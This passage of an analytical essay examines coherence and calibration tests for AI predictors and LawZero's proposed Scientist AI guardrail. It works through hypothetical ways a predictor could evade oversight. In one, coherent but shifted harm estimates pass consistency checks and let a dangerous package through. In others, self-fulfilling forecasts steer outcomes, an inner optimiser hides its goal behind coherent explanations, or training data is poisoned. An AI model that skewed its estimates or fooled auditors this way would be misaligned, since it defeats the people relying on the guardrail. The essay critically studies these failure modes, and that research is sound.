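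Kato uses a betting argument to show that no other pattern of outcomes would give a smaller error. A bettor trades half-tickets, choosing each trade based only on that ticket's price. They buy A at 0 and sell it at 1. They buy "not A" at 3/4, sell it at 1/4 and ignore it at 1/2. In group 3, they pay 3/8 for half-tickets on both outcomes, exactly one of which pays 1/2, so they gain 1/8. In group 4, they sell both for 5/8 and pay out 1/2, again gaining 1/8. They can't lose in groups 1 and 2, so their average profit is at least 1/16. A bettor with these stakes can't earn more on average than the average calibration error, so that error is also at least 1/16.

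The average distance from coherence over the four groups is also 3/16. An auditor who reported that number as ordinary calibration error would claim three times as much error as can be proved from the answers.

Kato tested the method on four real predictors that sorted texts into categories: a commercial model called Jev, two small open models and an older type of classifier. The texts were news articles with four possible topics and encyclopedia entries with 14. He registered his plan before collecting the main data, and his certificates were lower bounds that would all be valid together with 95% confidence. They were positive for all seven combinations of predictor and text set he tested, ranging from 0.029 for Jev on news articles to 0.194 for Qwen3.5-4B on encyclopedia entries. Each became positive after between 170 and 1,580 items. He left out the eighth combination, Jev on encyclopedia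 entries, because it had not met his criterion for further testing in a pilot.

A certificate of 0.029 means that the average calibration error, weighted across the questions, is at least 2.9 percentage points. This assumes that the items are independent draws from the same source and that the tester described the logical relations correctly. When Kato estimated the calibration errors using the correct categories, the certificate was between about half and nine-tenths of the estimate in every case. Certificates can't be used to rank predictors, because a predictor with a lower bound of 0.029 could have a larger actual error than one with a lower bound of 0.194.

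Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, found a similar problem with Jev on different data. They used 160 items with three possible labels each. When they asked about each label separately, Jev's three probabilities summed to 1.14 on average. Exactly one label was correct for each item, so the frequencies have to sum to 1, and Jev overestimated the three labels by 0.14 in total, whichever labels were correct.

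A certificate of zero means only "not refuted", as with Kato's coherent but badly wrong spam filter. Zero can also mean that a method is too weak, as his results on real predictors show. On two of the seven combinations, a second method, which assumes a fixed number of items, gave a bound of zero, while his main method gave bounds of 0.029 and 0.054 on the same answers.

Making the answers coherent can even cause miscalibration and hide it. For groups 1 and 2 alone, the original answers are calibrated if A happens only in group 2. The nearest coherent answers are 3/4 and 1/4 when A is true, and 1/4 and 3/4 when it is false. These have a better Brier score, 0.0625 instead of 0.125. But A happens every time the predictor says 3/4 and never when it says 1/4, so every adjusted answer is off by 1/4. The certificate for the adjusted answers is nevertheless zero.

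### Errors that cancel when answers are compared

As the project example showed, a mistake in one answer will probably conflict with the other answers, but a bad prior used for every answer creates no conflict. This difference also explains why coherence and accuracy are correlated.

In Potash's test, suppose the direct answer has error s + e₁ and the combined answer has error s + e₂, both in log-odds, where s is the error they share and e₁ and e₂ are separate errors. The residual is the difference between the answers, e₁ − e₂, so the shared error cancels out.

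The following table gives the typical (root-mean-square) size of the separate and shared errors for three imaginary predictors. In all three, the separate errors are independent of each other and of the shared error. The last row has the same shift as the predictor in the project example, whose log-odds of harm are 1.56 below the reference.

| Predictor | Shared error | Separate error | Residual | Error of the direct answer |
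|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.32 |
| Careless | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| Shifted | 1.56 | 0 | 0 | 1.56 |

The more coherent of the careful and careless predictors is also more accurate, but the shifted predictor is the most coherent of the three and by far the least accurate. Coherence is therefore a good guide to accuracy among predictors that differ mainly in their separate errors.

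Ordinary language models seem to be such a group. One source of separate errors is noise, meaning that a model gives different answers when someone repeats or rewords a question. Potash measured this by asking some questions in three wordings. For GLM, most of the residual came from changes in wording, so averaging several answers would reduce it. Gemini's answers varied about as much, but some of its contradictions appeared in every wording.

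Noise can't be the whole explanation. In Andrews and Sarkar's study, GPT-OSS-120B answered 95% of the questions the same way in all five attempts, but its answers to different questions still conflicted. Difficult reasoning also causes separate errors. In Potash's study, residuals were close to zero on most questions that supplied all the numbers and needed only a short calculation. They were largest on questions that combined several linked claims with verbal descriptions of source reliability, where Claude Haiku's averaged 0.80. A model that makes mistakes in such reasoning will make different mistakes on different questions, which harms both coherence and accuracy.

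More reasoning doesn't necessarily make a model more coherent, however. The two most coherent models in Potash's study used about 400 to 500 tokens of reasoning per answer, while three less coherent ones used 4,400 to 7,200. When different wordings of the same question led a model to reason for longer, its answers became neither more nor less coherent.

None of these studies tested a predictor with a large, coordinated bias like the shifted one. The correlations they found are useful for choosing between ordinary models, but may not hold for a predictor whose errors are all in the same direction.

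Andrews and Sarkar came closest in an experiment that added an irrelevant personal note to the prompt. In one note the user said they felt really optimistic, and in another that they had invested about 10% of their savings in the company. Both notes made GPT-OSS-120B's forecasts significantly less coherent, and the optimistic one was among the most disruptive of the seven they tried. If a note makes a model raise its probability for every event, including opposite ones, the probabilities of opposite events will sum to more than 1, and a bettor can make a guaranteed profit. But if the note makes the model raise the probability of a gain and lower the probability of a loss by the same amount, the guaranteed profit won't change.

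A tester could detect that second effect without waiting for the outcome by comparing forecasts for the same stock with and without the note. But a model that was always biased toward gains would give the same forecasts either way, so the tester would need the actual returns to detect the bias.

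## The Scientist AI predictor and a consistent underestimate of harm

LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is developing a predictor called Scientist AI. A user gives it a statement, such as "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", and it returns the probability that the statement is true. LawZero wants these probabilities to approximate a Bayesian posterior, which follows from a prior over theories of the world and a large body of data. Training would never reward the predictor for the effects of its answers.

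Researchers could use such a predictor to assess hypotheses, but LawZero also wants to use it as a guardrail for AI systems. Before a system acts or releases an answer, the guardrail estimates how much doing so would raise the risk of a harm the designers specified. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The predictor gives the steps a 55% chance of working and estimates a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm, so the system withholds it.

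The guardrail compares the log-odds of harm with and without the action. Suppose an AI agent asks to install a software package, the harm is a security breach, and the guardrail blocks any action that raises the log-odds of a breach by 2 or more.

| Probability of | Reference | Low estimate |
|---|---|---|
| The package being malicious | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| A breach, if the package is malicious | 0.60 | 0.60 |
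| A breach, if the package is harmless | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| A breach after installation | 0.187 | 0.040 |
| A breach without installation | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| **Increase in log-odds from installing** | **3.1** | **1.4** |

The guardrail blocks the package when it uses the reference probabilities, but lets the agent install the package when it uses the low estimate. Both sets of probabilities are coherent, so both would pass a consistency test.

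People will notice and complain if the predictor overestimates harm, because the guardrail will block useful actions. An underestimate lets a dangerous action through, and if the underestimate is coherent, people may not notice it until the breach occurs.

Some coherent underestimates would not defeat this guardrail. A predictor that divided the odds of a breach by 4.75 whether or not the agent installed the package would put the two probabilities at about 0.046 and 0.002. The increase in log-odds would still be 3.1, because the comparison cancels a bias that affects both odds equally, so the dangerous bias is one about what the action would cause.

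*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) argues that its training method is very unlikely to produce a predictor that underestimates harm in a coordinated way. Coherence is one part of the argument, which also relies on the form of the training data, the training objective and an estimate of how rare dangerous predictors are.

### Separating claims from facts

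People often write things that are false or self-serving, and a model that learns to continue their text learns to write such things too. Bengio and colleagues would therefore convert the training text into two kinds of record, a process they call contextualization. They would enter direct measurements, the results of running computer code and proven statements as facts, and almost everything else as communication acts, which record who said something, where and when.

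The sentence "The Earth is flat" would become a record that a certain society published that claim in a certain year. The record is true even though the claim is false. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues point out in *The Scientist AI* that if someone flooded the internet with such claims, a predictor trained on these records would learn more about the people making them, but would not necessarily assign a higher probability to a flat Earth.

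The predictor must still estimate whether each claim is true. A second component, the Explainer, proposes statements that might explain a record, and the predictor assigns them probabilities. If the record is that someone claimed X, the Explainer has to include "X is true" among the possible explanations.

Suppose a software firm writes that its package is safe. If the firm would write this 95% of the time when the package is safe and 90% of the time when it isn't, a predictor that starts at 0.80 for "the package is safe" should move only to 0.81. The firm's claim is very weak evidence, and the predictor can give it little weight without ignoring it. But this result depends on the 90% figure, and a predictor that trusts software firms too much will set that figure too low and raise its probability of safety too far.

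Bengio and colleagues set out what contextualization has to achieve but don't provide a finished algorithm for it.

### Training that ignores consequences

The training objective, J, measures how far the predictor's answers are from the posterior. It is zero if every answer matches the posterior and positive otherwise. J compares the answers with a prior and a dataset as well as with each other, so it is not a consistency test.

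Bengio and colleagues also forbid any training signal that depends on what happens when someone uses the predictor's answers. Developers may not reward a version of the predictor for the effects of its forecasts, or choose between two versions on that basis. They may still train it to predict those effects, as the guardrail requires. LawZero illustrates the danger with a footballer who has to forecast Brazil's result while playing for Brazil. He can make his forecast accurate by predicting a defeat and then playing badly.

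The formal version of this rule, consequence invariance, uses relabellings of the future, which swap possible futures while leaving the past and all prior probabilities unchanged. Training is consequence-invariant if it treats a predictor and its relabelled counterpart the same way, so that it cannot favour one of two futures that the prior treats alike.

Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a marker that moves one step left or right along a number line. The chance of a step to the right equals the predictor's published forecast when that forecast is between 1/4 and 3/4, so every forecast in this range is self-fulfilling. A predictor could steer the marker toward +5 by forecasting a high chance of a step to the right when the marker is below 5 and a low chance when it is above. These forecasts would be coherent and well calibrated, so testing for either property would not reveal the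 steering.

In this example, swapping left and right is a relabelling that preserves the prior. If an invariant predictor favours a right step at +3, it must favour a left step equally strongly at −3, so it can't push the marker toward +5 from both places. It could still steer the marker toward zero, because the swap leaves zero where it is.

The requirement applies to the training process, so a trained predictor could still break the symmetry through ordinary errors. Bengio and colleagues therefore need a separate argument that these errors are unlikely to add up to something dangerous.

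### The bound on dangerous predictors

In this argument, a predictor is dangerous if using it behind its own guardrail would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a set limit, compared with a system that never answers. The argument covers harms that require many coordinated errors or very large errors. An attack on 10,000 systems through thousands of wrongly approved packages would qualify, whereas a single bad installation might be an honest mistake.

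Bengio and colleagues group all the networks that training could produce into narrow bands according to their value of J. They then define two numbers:

- R_shell is the largest share of dangerous networks in any band when developers set the networks' parameters at random, before training.
- C_bad is the largest factor by which training can multiply the dangerous share of any band.

They prove that at every stage of training, the probability of having a dangerous predictor is at most C_bad × R_shell. For example, if R_shell were one in a billion and C_bad were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. In each band, the dangerous share starts at no more than R_shell and grows by a factor of at most C_bad. The limit therefore holds in every band, and so overall, whichever bands training favours.

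The theorem does not establish whether the two numbers are small, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that neither can be calculated directly in practice. They expect C_bad to be small because training contains no signal that points toward harmful outcomes. Training could still favour dangerous networks by accident if they shared some feature that helps a network learn.

They expect R_shell to be small because harm requires many errors in the same direction. In their example, harm from a mental-health chatbot requires its guardrail to wrongly approve 100 harmful messages to each of 100 users. If one network in 100 made each error and the errors were independent, the share of networks that made all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (Bengio, 2025) makes a similar calculation for the board game Go. If one move in 100 is good and a player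 needs 100 good moves to win, random play wins with probability 10⁻²⁰⁰.

Coherence undermines the assumption that errors are independent. Suppose a predictor derives 10,000 answers from one estimate of how common malicious packages are. If that estimate is too low, all 10,000 answers will be too low and consistent with each other. If one network in 100 has such an estimate, then one in 100 makes all 10,000 errors.

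Bengio and colleagues say that their chatbot figure is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. They also acknowledge in an appendix that dangerous networks might not be rare if networks with the same loss commonly vary in the directions where the harmful errors lie. A shared underestimate of harm might be such a direction, depending on how real networks represent harm, which the theorem can't establish.

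### When the explanation is shifted too

The safety case uses consistency to answer the objection that a network might know an action is dangerous without reporting it. Researchers call the problem of extracting such hidden knowledge "eliciting latent knowledge."

Part of the reply relies on the Explainer. The predictor can support a harm estimate with a chain of statements in ordinary language, each with its own probability. Bengio and colleagues argue that a plausible-looking rationale that doesn't support its conclusion "must violate the probabilistic consistency constraints" among those statements, and that J will penalise it.

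This is correct for a predictor that distorts only the conclusion. Suppose it gives the software package a 30% chance of being malicious and uses the usual chances of a breach for malicious and harmless packages, but puts the overall probability of a breach at 0.040. The first three figures imply an overall probability of 0.187, so the predictor's explanation contradicts its conclusion.

A predictor that also lowers the probability of malice to 5% avoids the contradiction, since 0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.01 is about 0.040. Its rationale might be that the package is probably the harmless work of a new developer, and its conclusion follows from that premise.

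An auditor can ask for the reasons behind the 5%. Suppose the evidence is that someone has scrambled the package's code to make it hard to read. In the reference distribution, 2% of packages are malicious, and scrambled code appears in 42% of malicious packages and 2% of harmless ones. By Bayes' rule, a scrambled package is malicious with probability 0.30. To get 0.05 from the same base rate, the predictor could claim that about 16% of harmless packages have scrambled code. But then about 17% of all packages would have scrambled code, compared with 2.8% in the reference distribution, and anyone with a large sample of packages could see the error.

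The predictor could instead keep the overall figure at 2.8% and put the rate of scrambled code at 7% in malicious packages and 2.7% in harmless ones. It would then match every count of scrambled packages, like the predictor that forecast the warnings perfectly in the project example, and only records of which packages turned out to be malicious could refute it. Detailed explanations help because they give the auditor more claims to compare with records, but where there are no records, a coherent explanation is no better supported than the conclusion it explains.

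Bengio and colleagues accept that consistency doesn't rule out this kind of predictor. Their remaining worry is an inner optimiser, a part of the network that pursues its own goal and "produces generally coherent explanations while steering safety-critical outputs". They reply that it would either reveal its goal in explanations that people can audit, or have to make many safety answers deviate from the posterior. J would penalise those deviations, and Bengio and colleagues expect such coordinated patterns to be rare.

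Fornasiere and colleagues claim, more modestly, that explicit reasoning should make hidden preferences harder to conceal and easier to find. The package example supports this, since a distortion has to extend to the explanations and match the available records. But the reply to a fully coherent distortion depends on J and rarity, which both involve the posterior.

### A biased network and a biased target

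A harm estimate can be too low because the network departs from the posterior, or because the posterior itself is too low. The training objective penalizes the low estimate in the first case and rewards it in the second, even if the two estimates are identical.

| | Biased network | Biased target |
|---|---|---|
| Reference probability of malice | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Posterior probability of malice | 0.30 | 0.05 |
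| Network's answer | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Does J penalise this answer? | Yes | No |
| Would J penalise an answer of 0.30? | No | Yes |

If the network is biased, better training should raise its answer toward 0.30. But J averages over very many questions, so a low J doesn't guarantee an accurate answer to each one. Suppose J is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the posterior, and 1% of the training questions are about dangers like the malicious package. A network that answers 0.040 instead of 0.187 on these, and is perfect on everything else, has an average loss of about 0.0016 nats. A network that answers 45% to every question where the posterior is 50% has an average loss of 0.005 nats, about three times as much, even though the first network is the dangerous one.

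Bengio and colleagues require safety questions to have substantial weight in training, so that such errors are penalized more. They also compare networks within bands of equal loss, because a low loss doesn't rule out danger.

Training can't compute J exactly either, because nobody can add up the probabilities of all possible theories. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose training a network to sample theories and checking the probability it gives each one against the theory's prior times its likelihood. They compare this to searching for every mountain in the world with only an altimeter. If the network never samples a theory in which a certain action is dangerous, it may receive no visible penalty for the omission. They suggest supplying all existing human scientific theories as candidates, which would at least prevent the network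 from overlooking dangers scientists already know about.

None of this helps if the target is biased. A perfectly trained network would reproduce the posterior's 0.05, and J would be zero. More computing power would bring an imperfect network closer to that same wrong answer. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) presents accuracy and safety as reinforcing each other, but in that argument accuracy means closeness to the posterior.

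The safety theorem also uses the posterior to define danger. Suppose installing the package is the system's only decision, and the limit on added risk is again 2. Under the biased posterior, installation raises the log-odds of a breach by 1.4, so the predictor that allows it counts as safe. The same predictor is dangerous under the reference probabilities, where the increase is 3.1. The theorem holds in both cases, but with the biased posterior its guarantee applies to the underestimated risk.

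Consequence invariance doesn't exclude a biased prior. Bengio and colleagues write that the definition provides "neutrality only up to the evenness of the prior". They prove that the posterior is consequence-invariant for any prior, because the permitted relabellings are those that leave that prior unchanged. An invariant predictor must treat two futures alike if the prior gives them equal probability, but if someone builds a prior that gives the safer future more probability, swapping the two is no longer a permitted relabelling.

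They acknowledge this dependence. They list a neutral prior and neutral data among the main assumptions of the safety case, and they state that a bad prior or too little data can make the posterior wrong. Their guarantee is relative to the posterior, and they say their theorems don't establish whether the posterior recognises the relevant dangers. They treat as out of scope the possibility that someone engineers the prior or selects the data so that the posterior leads to harm. They think such data would be difficult to select on purpose and very unlikely to arise by accident.

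That may be right about data that steer the world toward a specific, complicated harm, but an ordinary underestimate can arise without such design. If companies report their successes more often than their accidents, the dataset will contain too few accidents. Contextualization lets the predictor correct for this, provided it gives enough probability to the theory that companies leave accidents out.

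An example from Fornasiere and colleagues shows how similar the two kinds of bias can be. They say that a classifier trained with double weight on one class has a preference, while one trained on the ordinary log score doesn't. If 30% of packages are malicious and the developers double the weight on harmless ones, the best answer under the weighted score is 0.30 / (0.30 + 1.40), or about 0.18. The developers would get the same answer from the ordinary score if their dataset contained every harmless package twice, so the second classifier would be just as biased even though its training objective contains no preference.

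### Why a unique answer can still be biased

In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues emphasise that the training objective has a single best solution, and they include this uniqueness among their safeguards against agentic (goal-pursuing) behaviour. Uniqueness is an advantage because, if two answers to a question had the same loss, a network could systematically give the one with a particular effect on the world without penalty. With only one best answer, every departure from it is an error that training can in principle correct.

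They define that answer as the distribution in which each theory's probability is proportional to its prior times its likelihood. Once someone has chosen the prior, there is only one such answer and the network has to give it, but a different prior leads to a different answer. In the package example, scrambled code has a probability of 0.42 if the package is malicious and 0.02 if it is harmless. A 2% prior for malice then gives a posterior of 30%, while a 0.25% prior gives 5%.

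Bengio and colleagues propose a prior that favours simple theories, in which a theory's probability falls exponentially with the length of its description. This is a reasonable way to avoid choosing a probability for each theory by hand, but the length of a description depends on the language it is written in. Suppose each extra bit halves a theory's prior, and one language needs three more bits than another to describe malicious packages. The language with longer descriptions makes the odds of malice eight times lower, which reduces the posterior from 30% to about 5%, even if nobody intended that effect.

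The 2025 paper acknowledges that the choice of language is important but leaves it open. In a talk the same year, Bengio assumed that somebody would supply "a fairly uninformed flat prior". In the 2026 paper, he and his colleagues argue that a broad prior would give little weight to theories complicated enough to support a difficult harmful plan. This is a reason to doubt that the posterior would contain an elaborate plot, but it doesn't show that the prior gives ordinary dangers the right weight.

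### Statements that nobody observes

Data can outweigh a prior only on matters the data cover, so the prior has the most influence over statements that no data settle, such as what a person intends or whether an action would cause a disaster that has never happened.

Suppose, for example, that company records show more breaches on computers with a certain package than on those without it. The package may cause breaches, or careless administrators may install it and also leave their computers open to attack. If both theories predict exactly the same records, a predictor whose prior gives the first theory a 2% chance and the second 98% will still give the first 2% after a million records. But the guardrail's decision depends on which theory is true, because blocking the package prevents breaches only if the package causes them.

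Critics outside LawZero have objected more generally that a system that doesn't act on the world can't learn what causes what. That is too strong, since causes come before their effects and the dataset can include experiments that people have run. An experiment that installed the package on randomly chosen computers would distinguish between the two theories. Bengio and colleagues also allow other parts of the system to search for information and use tools, and people can add the results of new experiments to a later dataset. But nobody can run a trial on a catastrophe, so the objection still has some force in the cases where the guardrail matters most.

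Bengio and colleagues accept that people's intentions, thoughts and beliefs can't be observed, and that a predictor can only infer their probabilities. The guarantee they offer for such cases is about statements like "the posterior probability of malice is below 10%". This is a mathematical claim about a given prior and dataset, so it is either true or false, and with enough computing power the predictor should get it right.

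This guarantee protects against poor calculation. But if a biased prior makes the posterior 0.05, a perfect predictor would correctly assign probability 1 to the posterior being below 10%. A user could easily mistake this certainty for strong evidence that the package is safe.

### Objections, replies and proposed experiments

Some critics argue that an AI system that can't act will fall behind those that can. In response, LawZero proposes that separate code, which people can audit, would run searches, use tools and choose actions, while the predictor would only supply probabilities. Others object that an honest answer to a question such as how to cure cancer could contain a dangerous plan. LawZero relies on the guardrail to withhold such answers, so the system's safety again depends on the accuracy of its harm estimates.

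An audience member asked Bengio after his 2025 talk which part of the programme might be hardest. Bengio replied that the predictor's statements might come to mean something different from what people mean by them. He had arguments that this shouldn't happen but couldn't completely rule it out. If "harm" came to exclude slow or indirect damage, for example, the predictor could consistently underestimate harm without contradicting itself. The 2026 paper argues that a drifted meaning would usually explain the data less well, and suggests tests with paraphrases, translations and contradictions. These tests would catch a meaning that changes with the wording, but might miss one that is too narrow in every wording.

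Another audience member asked whether someone could poison the data. Bengio replied that uncertain text would enter the dataset only as a record of who wrote it. In the 2026 paper, he and his colleagues call this protection partial, because an attacker might corrupt large parts of the dataset or the program that separates claims from facts.

The safety case contains no experimental results. Fornasiere and colleagues describe the system as work in progress and plan to test each component at increasing scale. Potash measured coherence in ordinary models, so those measurements don't supply the missing results.

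Bengio and colleagues propose training many networks from different random starting points and searching for dangerous ones among those with similar loss. Finding many would disprove the claim that R_shell is small, but finding none wouldn't prove it, because the search might have missed them. They also suggest checking whether anything that affects training, such as the slope of the loss, predicts which networks are dangerous. A strong relationship would suggest that C_bad could be large.

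Both experiments need a definition of danger, and in the safety case that definition comes from the posterior. They could therefore detect a network that is biased relative to the posterior, but not a bias in the posterior itself. LawZero could look for the second kind of bias by training predictors with different priors and datasets and comparing their estimates of harm. Large differences would show which estimates depend on the choice of prior or dataset.
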